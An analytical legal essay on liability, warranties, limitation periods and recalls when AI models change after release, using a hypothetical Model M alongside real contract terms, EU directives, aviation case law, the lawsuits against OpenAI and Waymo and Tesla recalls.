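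These rules cover goods, which the UCC defines as movable things. Courts have often treated software on a disc as goods, but someone who uses M online receives neither a disc nor a copy of the weights, so the arrangement looks more like a service. If a court agrees, the customer can't rely directly on the UCC's implied warranties and has to depend mainly on the contract and the state's general law. A court could still apply the UCC by analogy, so the outcome is hard to predict.

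If the UCC does apply, the next difficulty is the time limit in section 2-725. In the North Carolina General Assembly's version, *Statute of limitations in contracts for sale*, a buyer has four years to sue. The parties can shorten this to as little as one year but can't extend it. The four years normally start at delivery, even if the buyer doesn't know about the fault. But if a warranty "explicitly extends to future performance of the goods" and the fault can't be discovered until that performance, the time runs from when the buyer discovered the breach or should have done so.

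Nobody delivers an online model in the ordinary sense, so the result depends on what a court treats as delivery. Suppose a business signs up for M on 1 March 2026 and discovers on 1 July that the weights of 20 June have broken its software:

| How a court might see it | Breach caused by the June update | Time to sue ends |
|---|---|---|
| The developer delivered M once, by opening access on 1 March | None, because M worked on that day | 1 March 2030, for faults present at the start |
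| The developer delivers M again with each answer | From the first faulty answer, on or after 20 June | Four years after each faulty answer |
| The warranty explicitly covers future performance | Yes, and the customer discovered it on 1 July | 1 July 2030, or earlier if the customer should have noticed sooner |

The first reading works oddly for long contracts, because if the business were still using M in 2031 and another update broke its software, its time to sue would have ended before the fault existed. The second reading suits an online model better, but "tender of delivery" is a strange way to describe a chatbot's answer.

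Courts have sometimes read the exception broadly. One decision held that a merchant's warranty that an artwork is authentic extends to future performance, according to the case notes that the Hawaii State Legislature publishes with its version of the section. A promise that a snapshot will not change seems a stronger candidate for the exception, since it is expressly about the future. Claims for physical injury have their own legal basis and time limits.

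### What developers promise business customers

Sellers can replace most of these default rules by contract, and AI developers do. In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI warrants that during the contract its services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation". This looks like a promise about future performance. It also gives some legal force to OpenAI's statements about model names, since the documentation includes whatever OpenAI publishes about its services. If a snapshot's behaviour changed, a customer could cite OpenAI's statement that snapshots stay consistent. But the agreement doesn't tie the warranty to the documentation as of a particular date, so OpenAI could presumably edit the statement.

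OpenAI may update its services, and must email the customer if an update "materially reduces" their functionality. The agreement doesn't require it to do so before the update. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' notice. Five days is very short for a company to run its own tests, find another supplier and get its managers to agree. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* quotes the version dated January 2026, which still contains the clause.

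Leaving could also be expensive. Under the 2025 agreement, any unpaid part of a minimum spending commitment is due immediately when the contract ends, unless the customer ended it "for cause". The agreement doesn't specify whether leaving because of a harmful update counts. If a customer had committed to spend $60,000 and had paid $20,000, it might owe the other $40,000. OpenAI gave the US government better terms in a version that a federal purchasing agency approved in April 2026, which drops the sentence on unpaid commitments and adds a pro rata refund for services OpenAI discontinues.

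In Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company warrants only that it has the authority to make the contract. It provides its services "as is" and excludes all implied warranties. In the main terms, it promises 30 days' notice of changes to the terms but not of changes to a model. Anthropic tells customers in its documentation that the weights behind a model name stay the same, but that page isn't obviously among the documents that the terms list as the whole agreement. So OpenAI's looser promise about snapshots may be easier to enforce, though Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

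Google (2026) promises cloud customers 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service or an important function. The promise doesn't apply if Google replaces the service or function with something "materially similar", and a newer model behind the same name would often meet that description. Google's clause and other developers' retirement notices help customers when a supplier shuts down a model, but offer little protection when it substitutes a new one.

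Customers have even less protection when they use a preview. OpenAI may change previews at any time without notice and accepts no liability for them. If M's developer used similar terms, the 20 firms in the January preview had no warranty, even if they relied heavily on M.

### Two customers after 20 June

Suppose a retired teacher in Lyon paid €240 on 1 March for a year of the M app. She uses it to transcribe old parish registers for her family history, and after 20 June M starts modernising the spelling of the names.

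If the developer advertised M for transcribing documents, she can argue that the service no longer conforms to the contract. She first has to give the developer a chance to fix the fault. If it doesn't, and the fault is more than minor, she can end the contract and recover the price for the whole period from 20 June, 254 of 365 days, or about €167. The refund covers both the faulty period and the unused one, so it is the same whether she leaves in July or October.

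If M still does everything that people can reasonably expect of a chatbot, she has to rely on Article 19. The developer broke that article's conditions by not announcing the change. She can end the contract if the harm to her use is more than minor, but she recovers only the price for the time after it ends. If she ends it on 20 July, she gets back about €147 for the remaining 224 days. The Directive sets no separate penalty for the missing notice and leaves any compensation for her spoiled transcriptions to national law.

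The second customer is an American wholesaler whose software sends orders to M's alias and needs the answer in a fixed format. The new weights add formatting marks, as GPT-4 did in June 2023, and the software stops reading orders for three days, which loses the wholesaler $30,000 in profit. The wholesaler isn't a consumer, so the outcome depends mostly on its contract.

Under terms like Anthropic's, the wholesaler has no warranty to rely on. Under terms like OpenAI's, it would have to show that M no longer matched its documentation, and the documentation would probably explain that the model behind an alias can change. The developer could also deny that the update reduced M's functionality, since the new weights may be better at most tasks. Even if the wholesaler won, both sets of terms generally exclude lost profits and limit damages to the fees of the previous 12 months. M had been on sale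 for less than four months, so at $500 a month the limit would be about $2,000.

A company that builds a consumer app on M's alias is in the worst position, because it owes its European customers conformity throughout their contracts while its own supplier may have promised it nothing. EU law gives the company a right to recover from whoever earlier in the supply chain caused the fault, but national law determines how, and a limit on damages in the developer's contract may leave the company bearing most of the loss.

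### Whether using an alias means agreeing to change

A developer can reasonably argue that a business accepts changes when it chooses an alias. The wholesaler could have called the snapshot if it wanted M to stay the same, and the documentation explained the difference. By calling the alias, it got improvements without having to do anything.

This argument is convincing for ordinary updates, but a customer who agrees that a model will change hasn't agreed to every possible change. If documentation describes an alias as pointing to the latest version of M, a customer has accepted newer versions of M, but not obviously a smaller model that the developer substitutes to save money. The argument also fails if customers can't tell whether a name is an alias, as with gpt-6-astra, because a customer who reasonably took the name for a snapshot hasn't agreed to any change.

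The argument is much weaker for consumers. Most people who open a chatbot app never choose between an alias and a snapshot. Under the Directive, a consumer gives up an expected quality only if the supplier specifically explains that a particular characteristic falls short and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this when making the contract. Using an alias can't meet these conditions, because nobody knows at that point which characteristic a later update will make worse.

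A business with enough bargaining power could avoid the argument by putting a test in the contract. The wholesaler might supply 500 sample orders and have the developer promise that, for the next two years, any model behind the alias will return at least 495 of them in the right format. The developer could still change the weights as often as it liked. The promise would also expressly cover future performance, so under the UCC the time to sue would run from the day the wholesaler discovered, or should have discovered, a failure.

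## Liability for defects that arise after release, and when the time to sue runs out

The user who follows the product's advice on 5 January 2027 and is physically injured may have a product liability claim against M's developer. Such a claim doesn't depend on a contract, so a limit on damages in the wholesaler's contract doesn't determine what the developer owes the user. Under the strictest form of product liability law, the injured person must show that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless.

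Makers' classic defence to such claims is that the product was sound when it left them. If a ladder breaks because its owner left it in the rain for six years, the maker isn't responsible. But suppose M gave safe answers about combining medicines at its launch in March and dangerous ones after the June update. M was also sound at release, but only its developer could have introduced the defect.

### How the new EU directive limits the defence

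The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) closes this gap for products released from 9 December 2026. It replaces a directive from 1985 and expressly covers software, including software that people use only online. A maker can still escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it placed the product on the market. Under Article 11(2), however, it loses this defence if the defect is due to any of the following, and the cause was within its control:

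- a related digital service, such as the live traffic data in a navigation system;
- software, including updates and upgrades;
- a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe;
- a substantial modification of the product.

A maker has control as long as it can supply updates, itself or through someone else. The developer of an online model therefore keeps control until it shuts the model down. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it. Under the Directive's recitals, it isn't liable for a security update that the owner failed to install.

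Continual learning doesn't relieve the developer of liability either. In the recitals, the European Union states that a maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. If Composer learned dangerous behaviour from its users' reactions, Cursor couldn't escape liability by blaming those users.

A developer may still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge while the product was under its control. For a ladder, that mostly means knowledge that existed at the time of sale, but M's developer has to keep up with research for as long as it runs M. Once researchers had published evidence that training on insecure code can make a model hostile on other subjects, a developer could hardly call such an effect undiscoverable. Member states may remove this defence for certain kinds of product.

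The Directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove a defect. If the injured user presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose its logs. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

### Whether bad advice is a defective product

The developer's best argument may be that M's advice is information. According to the recitals, information is not a product, so the rules don't apply to the content of e-books or media files. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view under the old directive in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

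A chatbot differs from the newspaper because M's software produced the answer, whereas the newspaper printed a columnist's mistake. The Directive also names the providers of AI systems as manufacturers. If a court treated every answer as mere information, the Directive would cover very little of what a chatbot does. The injured user therefore has the better argument, but no court has applied the new wording yet.

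### Losses the directive leaves out

The Directive entitles people to compensation for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the loss of data not used for work. A developer can't exclude or limit this liability in its terms of use.

The Directive doesn't cover many of the losses that AI models cause. The wholesaler whose software stopped reading orders would recover nothing under it, because the wholesaler is a company and lost only money. The Directive also doesn't cover discrimination or breaches of privacy by themselves. An applicant unfairly rejected by the customer's fine-tuned version of M has to rely on other laws, even if the fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification and makes the customer a manufacturer. If M deleted the retired teacher's family photographs, she could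 claim the cost of recovering them, but an accountant couldn't claim the cost of recovering deleted client files.

### Three years from knowledge, ten years from release

Two time limits apply to a claim under the Directive, and they start from different events.

The limitation period in Article 16 is three years, starting when the injured person knows, or reasonably should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the company responsible. Suppose the user learns from a news report on 1 June 2027 that M had been giving dangerous advice in January. If the user had no earlier reason to suspect a defect, the time to sue ends on 1 June 2030. Silent updates may delay the start of the three years, since users who don't know that the model changed will take longer to suspect a defect, whereas announcing a fault makes the period start sooner.

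The expiry period in Article 17 is ten years from the day the maker placed the defective product on the market. The claim then ends, even if the injured person had no way of knowing about the defect. If an injury is slow to appear, as with some diseases, the period is 25 years. Someone who sues before the period ends can continue the case afterward.

A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but smaller updates don't. Under Recital 40, if a software update or "the continuous learning of an AI system" substantially modifies a product, the modified product counts as made available when the modification is actually made, regardless of when a user first notices it or the developer announces it.

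If product safety law has a test for whether a change is substantial, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, that test applies. For other products, a change is substantial under the Directive if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk. Recital 39 describes a looser test, under which a change in the risk alone would be enough. If the two conflict, the test in the Directive's articles prevails, because recitals can't override the binding text.

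If a series of small updates is substantial only in total, a court could use the developer's records to find the day the accumulated change became substantial, or it could decide that the period for suing never restarted.

The second answer could have absurd results. Suppose M's developer maintains the launch version with small updates for ten years. On 20 February 2036, an update makes M's medical advice dangerous, and someone is hurt on 5 March. If the ten years ran from M's launch, the claim expired on 1 March, four days before the injury. The injured person could argue that the defective product was the February version, which was two weeks old. But under recital 58, ordinary updates don't affect the original expiry period, so the argument might fail.

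### Model M on either side of 9 December

The ten-year limit makes no difference to the user injured on 5 January 2027, who has until 2036 whichever release date is used. Which directive applies does matter. Under Article 21, the 1985 directive continues to govern products placed on the market before 9 December 2026. That directive doesn't mention software, and its defence that a product was sound at release has no exception for updates.

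Originally, the old directive covered products released before 9 December 2026 and the new one covered those released after it, so neither covered products released on that day. A correction in May 2026 changed the new directive's wording to "after 8 December 2026".

M's replacement arrives on 20 December, 11 days after the changeover. The result depends on what the court thinks the developer released that day:

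| View of the 20 December replacement | Directive that applies | Ten years end |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary upgrade of a product launched on 1 March | Old | 1 March 2036 |
| A substantial modification of that product | Disputed | 20 December 2036 if the new directive applies |
| A new product | New | 20 December 2036 |

The developer would argue for the first view, on the grounds that people use a chatbot and the model is a component of it, like the engine in a car. It would add that the name, the app and the purpose are the same, and that it foresaw in its first risk assessment that it would replace the model from time to time. If the January preview counts as the first release, the ten years would end even earlier, on 10 January 2036.

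The injured user would reply that the model produced the harmful advice and that the developer had trained it from scratch. Nobody could have used it before 20 December. This seems the stronger argument, because the weights largely determine how safe a chatbot is. If it were rejected, a company could keep a series of new models under the 1985 rules by giving each one an old name.

The new directive's wording creates a difficulty for the middle view. The directive applies to products "placed on the market" after 8 December, and a product is placed on the market only once. For a substantial modification, though, Article 17 and recital 40 refer to a product "made available", which can happen many times. The developer could therefore argue that a modification restarts the ten years only for products already under the new directive, and that M isn't one of them. The user could cite recital 39,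 under which a substantially modified product "is considered to be a new product". A new product must have its own first release, which here would be 20 December.

If the developer had never replaced M, and the weights of 20 June had given the advice, the old directive would almost certainly apply. The developer would argue that the defect arose after the March launch. The user could best reply that the June weights were a separate product, defective from their first day.

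A kettle made in 2027 falls under the new directive even if its design dates from 2020, because the directive applies to each kettle separately. Users of an online model don't get individual copies, so its developer might argue that the old rules still apply to someone who signs up in 2030.

### Which member states are ready

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* reported the first adoption around the start of 2026. In September 2026, Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) reported that three member states had passed their laws and twelve had drafts, which left twelve at an earlier stage.

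If a country passes its law late, an injured user could lose their case as a result. Under settled EU case law, a private person can't enforce a directive directly against a company. National courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law. Someone who loses because of the delay may be able to claim compensation from the state instead.

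### American rules on design and later warnings

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under the Restatement, courts assess a design as of the time of sale or distribution. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe.

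It is hard to say when the sale of an online model happens. If the sale happened when the injured user signed up in March, the court would be examining weights that had nothing to do with the accident. Courts will more likely look at the version that the developer was distributing when the model gave the advice. In that case, if M's launch version answered the same question safely, that helps the claimant, because the launch version was a reasonable alternative design that the developer had already built.

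Many states also recognise a duty to warn after the sale. Under the *Restatement*, it applies if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. The seller must have known, or had reason to know, of a substantial risk. It must also be possible to identify and reach the users, and the danger must be serious enough to justify the burden of warning them. Unlike a ladder maker, which often doesn't know who owns its ladders, M's developer can show every user a warning the same day, so it could rarely argue that it was unable to identify or reach them.

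Some states also have a statute of repose, which bars claims a fixed number of years after the first sale, much like the EU's expiry period. Indiana's limit is ten years. No leading chatbot is old enough for such a limit to matter yet, so the best evidence of how courts would treat an updated product comes from aviation.

### Aircraft with new parts and old manuals

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 protects the makers of small aircraft from claims over accidents that happen more than 18 years after delivery. If a new part replaces an old one and allegedly causes an accident, a new 18-year period applies to that part but not to the rest of the aircraft.

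In April 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided in *McAuliffe v. Robinson Helicopter Co* whether the new part has to be different from the old one. Robinson had delivered a helicopter on 8 December 2000. On 14 December 2018, six days after the 18 years ended, its main rotor hub and blades were replaced with identical ones from Robinson. The helicopter broke up over Hawaii in April 2019, killing all three people on board. The parents of Ryan McAuliffe, a passenger, argued that the rotor was too light, a fault in both the old parts and the new.

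The trial court dismissed the case because the replacement hadn't changed the design. Two of the three appeal judges disagreed, since Congress had written "new" and "replaced", not "altered". They sent the case back to the trial court to consider whether the new parts had caused the crash. Judge Friedland dissented on this point, thinking the appeal court's own precedent required a material change. Robinson had until 13 October 2026 to seek review, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robinson Helicopter Company, Inc. v. Mirna McAuliffe* (2026).

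The Ninth Circuit's *Caldwell v. Enstrom Helicopter Corporation* (2000) is a closer parallel to an edited system prompt because it was about text. A helicopter ran out of usable fuel 23 years after its first sale. The pilot hadn't known that the engine couldn't burn the last two gallons, and the flight manual didn't mention it, though the maker had revised the manual several times. The court held that a flight manual is part of the aircraft, so revising it can restart the 18-year limit on suing, but only if the revision substantively changes the instructions that allegedly caused the accident. Changing the typeface or revising a section on another subject doesn't restart the limit.

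The Texas Supreme Court's *In re Bell Helicopter Services Inc* (2026), decided three days after *McAuliffe*, shows how strict this requirement is. A 20-year-old helicopter crashed, allegedly because of a loose engine panel, and its pilot was killed. His family argued that the manual should have warned against flying with the panel loose. Bell had issued 15 sets of revisions between 2002 and 2016, including four to the checklist that mentioned the panel, but it had never changed the instruction about the panel. The court barred the claim, reasoning that replacing one part, such as a bolt, doesn't make the whole engine new, and that a warning missing from the start doesn't count as a new part.

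Other courts are even stricter. The law firm Reed Smith (2001) questioned the reasoning in *Caldwell* and cited an earlier federal appeals court decision, under Indiana's ten-year limit, that a flight manual is neither a product nor a replacement part. Shackelford's *Is a Maintenance Manual a Part of a Helicopter* describes a California decision that a maintenance manual isn't a part. In Oklahoma, two pilots sued Cessna for failing to update its maintenance manual and lost. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Certiorari in GARA Case* (2024) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear their case.

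The aviation rule would suit the separable parts of an AI product. If a developer rewrote M's instructions about medicines, a new period could run for harm caused by those instructions, while an edit about tone would not start one. The rule is much harder to apply to the weights, because further training can change all of them slightly and nobody can identify which ones produced a piece of bad advice. A court would have to treat all the weights as one part, which every training step would replace. If a court applied *McAuliffe* literally, the result would be even stranger, since loading an identical copy of the weights onto a new server might restart the period.

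### Edits to a web page

In defamation law, by contrast, an author could face lawsuits for as long as a web page stayed online if each visit counted as a new publication. Most American states therefore follow the single-publication rule, under which the time to sue runs only once, from first publication.

New York's highest court applied the rule to the internet in *Firth v. State of New York* (2002). A state agency had posted a report on its website criticising an official, who sued more than a year later, after the time limit had passed. He argued that the agency had republished the report by adding another document to the site. The court rejected this because the new document was unrelated to the report, and it feared that treating such additions as republication would discourage people from updating their websites. In *Yeager v. Bowlin* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that a website republishes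 a statement only if its owner substantively changes the statement itself or directs it to a new audience.

The two analogies agree more than they seem to, since under both a change matters only if it concerns the thing that did the harm. For M's three changes, they would give roughly these results:

| Change to M | Aircraft-part rule | Web-page rule |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April: edited system prompt | New period for harm caused by the edited instructions | New period only if the edit substantively changed the harmful advice |
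| 20 June: weights trained further | New period for everything, if the weights are one part | Depends on whether the advice in question changed |
| 20 December: new model | New period | New period, unless the new model gives the same advice |

The web-page rule is the worse guide for physical injuries. A defamatory page harms one person's reputation, mostly when it first appears, and that person can sue straight away. But a chatbot can injure a different person each month, and someone hurt in the tenth year had no claim in the first. Free-speech concerns are also weaker when the claim is that a product's design was unsafe.

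### What the families suing OpenAI say about later changes

Current lawsuits rely on changes made after launch, but they don't yet raise the question of whether a claim is too old to bring. The best known is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in San Francisco that August, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

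The original complaint focused on the launch of GPT-4o, which the family said OpenAI had rushed. In October 2025 they added claims about later events. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) reports the allegation that OpenAI weakened its rules two months before the death by revising the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Futurism dates the alleged changes to May 2024, the month of GPT-4o's launch, and February 2025. The family's lawyers say the new claims change the case from one of reckless indifference to one of intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages (Ostrovsky, 2025).

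The family sued within five months of the death, well inside California's two-year limit, so they don't need the later changes to restart the limitation period. The changes are evidence of what OpenAI knew and chose. They may also support the design claim, because a stricter earlier rule suggests that a safer design was possible.

For this argument to work, the family will need evidence that OpenAI changed the weights, the prompt or the filters to match the edited Model Spec, and when it did so, because editing the document doesn't by itself alter a model. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* (2025) also describes ChatGPT's memory feature, which was on by default, stored details about Adam and used them to shape later answers. The product he was using in April was therefore different from the one he had started with in September, even apart from anything OpenAI did to the model.

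The courts have not yet settled whether OpenAI is liable. In late 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described several families' cases as they reached a San Francisco courtroom. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits on 16 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Two days earlier, eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares those cases with the states' earlier claims against Meta.

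### Whether restarting the clock discourages safety fixes

If changing a product exposes its maker to new lawsuits, the maker may prefer to change nothing. *Caldwell* raised this concern in aviation. Soon afterwards, AVweb's *GARA* warned that manufacturers might have unwittingly increased their liability by revising their manuals.

The Texas case shows how the law can favor a maker that gives no warning over one that gives an imperfect warning. Bell never added a warning about the loose panel, and the 18-year limit protected the company. If it had added a weak warning in 2013, the McAuliffes could have argued that the new wording caused the crash, and their claim might have survived. The Act does not protect a maker that knowingly conceals required safety information from the aviation regulator, but concealment is hard to prove, and the McAuliffes failed to prove it.

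The EU's rules largely avoid this problem. A fix that only reduces risk isn't a substantial modification under the Directive's test, so it doesn't restart the ten years. A maker that doesn't supply the updates a product needs for safety loses the defence that the product was sound at release. Under the Directive, releasing a better version later doesn't by itself make the earlier one defective. Similarly, in US federal courts, a claimant generally can't use a later repair as proof that the product was defective. California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the state's version of this rule doesn't cover strict liability claims. This could matter to OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco.

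However, a safety fix for an AI model can have side effects. Training that stops dangerous medical advice might make the model worse at recognising an emergency. If this creates a new hazard that the developer hadn't foreseen, the fix could be a substantial modification. A new period for suing would then seem justified, because users face a danger that didn't exist before.

The deterrent is also probably small in practice. Developers often retire a model within a year or two, and they update models to keep their customers, so a deadline in 2036 is unlikely to affect what they do now. A claim next year over a fault they knew about and didn't fix is a bigger threat to them. Refusing to restart the clock would be riskier, because a developer could then change a ten-year-old product every day without being liable for injuries caused by the latest version.

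## Recalling software and AI models

Product liability law compensates people after an injury, while a recall is meant to prevent further injuries. In the United States, a car recall is mainly a legal procedure in which the maker tells the regulator and the owners about a safety defect and repairs it free of charge. The repair doesn't always require a trip to a garage, and the owner may only have to let the car download new software overnight.

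Car makers have not always followed the procedure for such downloads. In September 2021, Tesla sent out an update that helped Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles in the dark. Tesla filed no recall, although the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was already investigating incidents in which Teslas on Autopilot had encountered parked emergency vehicles. In a letter that October, NHTSA (2021) told Tesla that a maker must file a recall notice for any remote update that "mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety".

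NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) sets out most of the procedure:

1. The maker or NHTSA decides that a product has a safety-related defect.
2. The maker reports the defect to NHTSA within five working days. According to the 2021 letter, this period can also start when the maker *should* have known.
3. The report identifies the affected products, estimates how many have the defect, and explains how they differ from similar products outside the recall. It also lists the events that led to the decision.
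4. The maker tells owners and dealers about the defect and provides the remedy.
5. The maker reports every quarter how many products it has repaired.

The maker doesn't need to have a repair ready when it files a recall report. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported on 12 June 2026 that its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways, according to NHTSA (2026). Waymo began installing the repair four days later.

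### Two million Teslas

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) covers 2,031,220 cars that Tesla built between October 2012 and 7 December 2023 with Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. The defect was that Autosteer's warnings and checks might not be enough to keep drivers attentive.

NHTSA had opened its investigation on 13 August 2021. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis, but on 5 December 2023 it decided to issue a recall to settle the matter. It filed the report on 12 December, five working days later, and planned to start sending out software version 2023.44.30 at about the same time. In the report, Tesla listed the defective component as every version of Autosteer before the repaired one.

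Tesla had repaired 1,821,966 of the recalled cars, or 89.7%, by its first quarterly report. Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) puts the total at 2,007,492, or 98.8%, at the end of 2025. The other 23,728 cars still had no recorded repair two years after the recall, even though the repair was a free download.

These figures show how many cars received the update, but not whether it worked. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) opened a second investigation on 25 April 2024, citing crashes that had happened after the repair. Part of the repair worked only if the owner switched it on, and drivers could easily switch it off. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had sent out other updates, apparently for the same problem, without including them in the recall.

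Not every remote repair leads to a second investigation. Tesla also recalled up to 376,241 cars from 2023 because their power steering could fail with software older than version 2023.38.4, Automotive Dive reported. NHTSA closed that case in June 2026, according to Quartz (2026).

### A defect that arrived in an update

The recall described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) is a closer parallel to an AI model, because an update caused the defect. Waymo's cars already had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus with flashing lights could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on.

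Waymo later traced the first known case to 22 September. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. Waymo installed a repair on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Its safety board decided only on 2 December that this was a recall, after comparing the cars with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. Waymo filed the report on 10 December, when none of its cars was running the defective software.

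Waymo filled in the production dates field on NHTSA's form with the dates of the software releases, 20 August to 5 November 2025. The recall therefore covers software from that period rather than a batch of cars. Waymo's earlier *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) also identifies the recall by software date, covering 1,212 vehicles with software released before 7 November 2024.

The public could see what Waymo said it had repaired and when, so outsiders could check its claims. Austin ISD, a Texas school district, counted 19 illegal passes in the 2025–26 school year, five of them after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that the updates were in place. Some of the cars in those five incidents may not yet have been repaired, but that can't explain the incidents of January 2026, which the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into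 Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened an investigation on 9 November 2026 into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete.

The construction-zone repair didn't last either. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (Waymo, 2026) states that all of Waymo's driverless cars had the new software by 29 June. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes at least eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, but days later three more cars drove into closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company filed two new recalls on 19 November, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. For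 now, the remedy for the closed-lane problem is to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the other recall, which concerns police hand signals.

Removing a function is a legitimate remedy. In 2022 Tesla recalled cars that could roll slowly through stop signs, and its update disabled the function, according to NHTSA (2022). A developer could likewise make a chatbot refuse all questions about drug doses until a better model was ready.

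### Numbers for approved software

American car makers certify their own vehicles and name software versions as they like. In the EU and many other places, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale, and UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, connects that approval to the software.

The regulation provides for an identifying number called an RXSWIN, where X is the number of the technical rule. Steering falls under Regulation 79, for example, so the number for steering software is R79SWIN. An inspector can read the number through the car's standard diagnostic socket.

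Before each update, the maker must assess whether it affects anything the authority approved. A new colour scheme for the map wouldn't, so the R79SWIN would stay the same. If a change to the steering software requires an extended or new approval, the maker must obtain it and change the number. The maker also keeps a register of the software versions covered by each number, with hashes or similar data that would reveal any alteration. The authority audits the maker's procedures, and the certificate for them lasts at most three years.

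A model name like M doesn't show whether the software is the same or whether the old approval still covers it, which this system treats as separate questions. With such a number, M's developer could have edited the system prompt's tone on 15 April and updated only the register. Before moving the alias on 20 June, it would have had to decide whether the new weights affected an approval. That is much harder to decide for a trained model than for a map display, because further training can have side effects.

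### Repair or improvement

The FDA has to distinguish recalls of medical software from ordinary improvements. Under its 2014 guidance, a change is an "enhancement" if it improves a device's performance or quality and doesn't remedy a violation of the law. If the device on the market does violate the law, repairing it is generally a recall, even if the maker repairs it remotely.

If a bug makes the alarm software for intensive care detect 80% of emergencies instead of 90%, correcting the bug is a recall. If the software works as authorized and the maker finds a way to detect 93%, the new version is an enhancement, though it may need its own authorization. If a correction is meant to reduce a risk to health, the maker must report it within ten working days. If the maker doesn't have to report a correction, it must keep a record of it and explain why no report was needed.

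The FDA's distinction between recalls and enhancements works because a medical device has a specification, which a general-purpose chatbot mostly lacks. A chatbot's developer could describe almost any repair as an enhancement, since the developer never said how often the model would get a drug dose right.

### Recall and withdrawal in the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a *recall* is a measure meant to get an AI system back from its deployers, take it out of service or disable it. A *withdrawal* is a measure meant to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. If M's developer switched off its chatbot for everyone, it would do both, because existing customers would lose the chatbot and new ones couldn't sign up.

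Repairing the chatbot would normally be neither a recall nor a withdrawal. The AI Act treats bringing a system into compliance as a separate corrective action, so a remote fix that American vehicle law calls a recall usually isn't one under the Act. From December 2027, the provider of a recruiting tool that breaks the rules will have to repair, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. The provider will also have to inform the tool's deployers and, if the tool presents a risk, the authorities.

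These definitions cover systems, but Article 93 lets the European Commission act against general-purpose models. The Commission can ask a provider to meet its duties, to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that doesn't comply. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue", in which the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

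The Commission has had this power only since 2 August 2026, and there seems to be no public record of it using Article 93 by early December. The lack of a record is weak evidence that it has done nothing, because talks under that article could take place in private.

### A recall notice for Model M

Suppose a rule like NHTSA's applied to M. A user is injured on 5 January 2027. On Friday 8 January, the developer concludes that the model it introduced on 20 December sometimes recommends dangerous doses of medicine. The developer would have until 15 January to file a notice. The table compares what it would need for that notice with Waymo's school-bus report. The figures for M are invented.

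| | Waymo's school-bus recall | Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | Cars drive on while the bus's lights are flashing | Dangerous doses in 1 of 2,000 answers about medicines, up from 1 in 50,000 |
| Affected version | Software from the release of 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November | Weights, prompt and filters in service from 20 December until the repair |
| Who or what is affected | 3,067 cars | Accounts that asked about medicines, and businesses that built on M |
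| Remedy | New software | The previous weights, or retrained ones |
| Evidence that it works | Waymo's monitoring, police citations and the school district's records | Repeated tests, preferably by outsiders |

The defect is hard to define because any model will occasionally give a bad answer. The developer has to report a rate of bad answers, and someone must decide what rate is too high. Waymo's board could compare its cars with human drivers, and M's developer could compare M with its launch version or with pharmacists.

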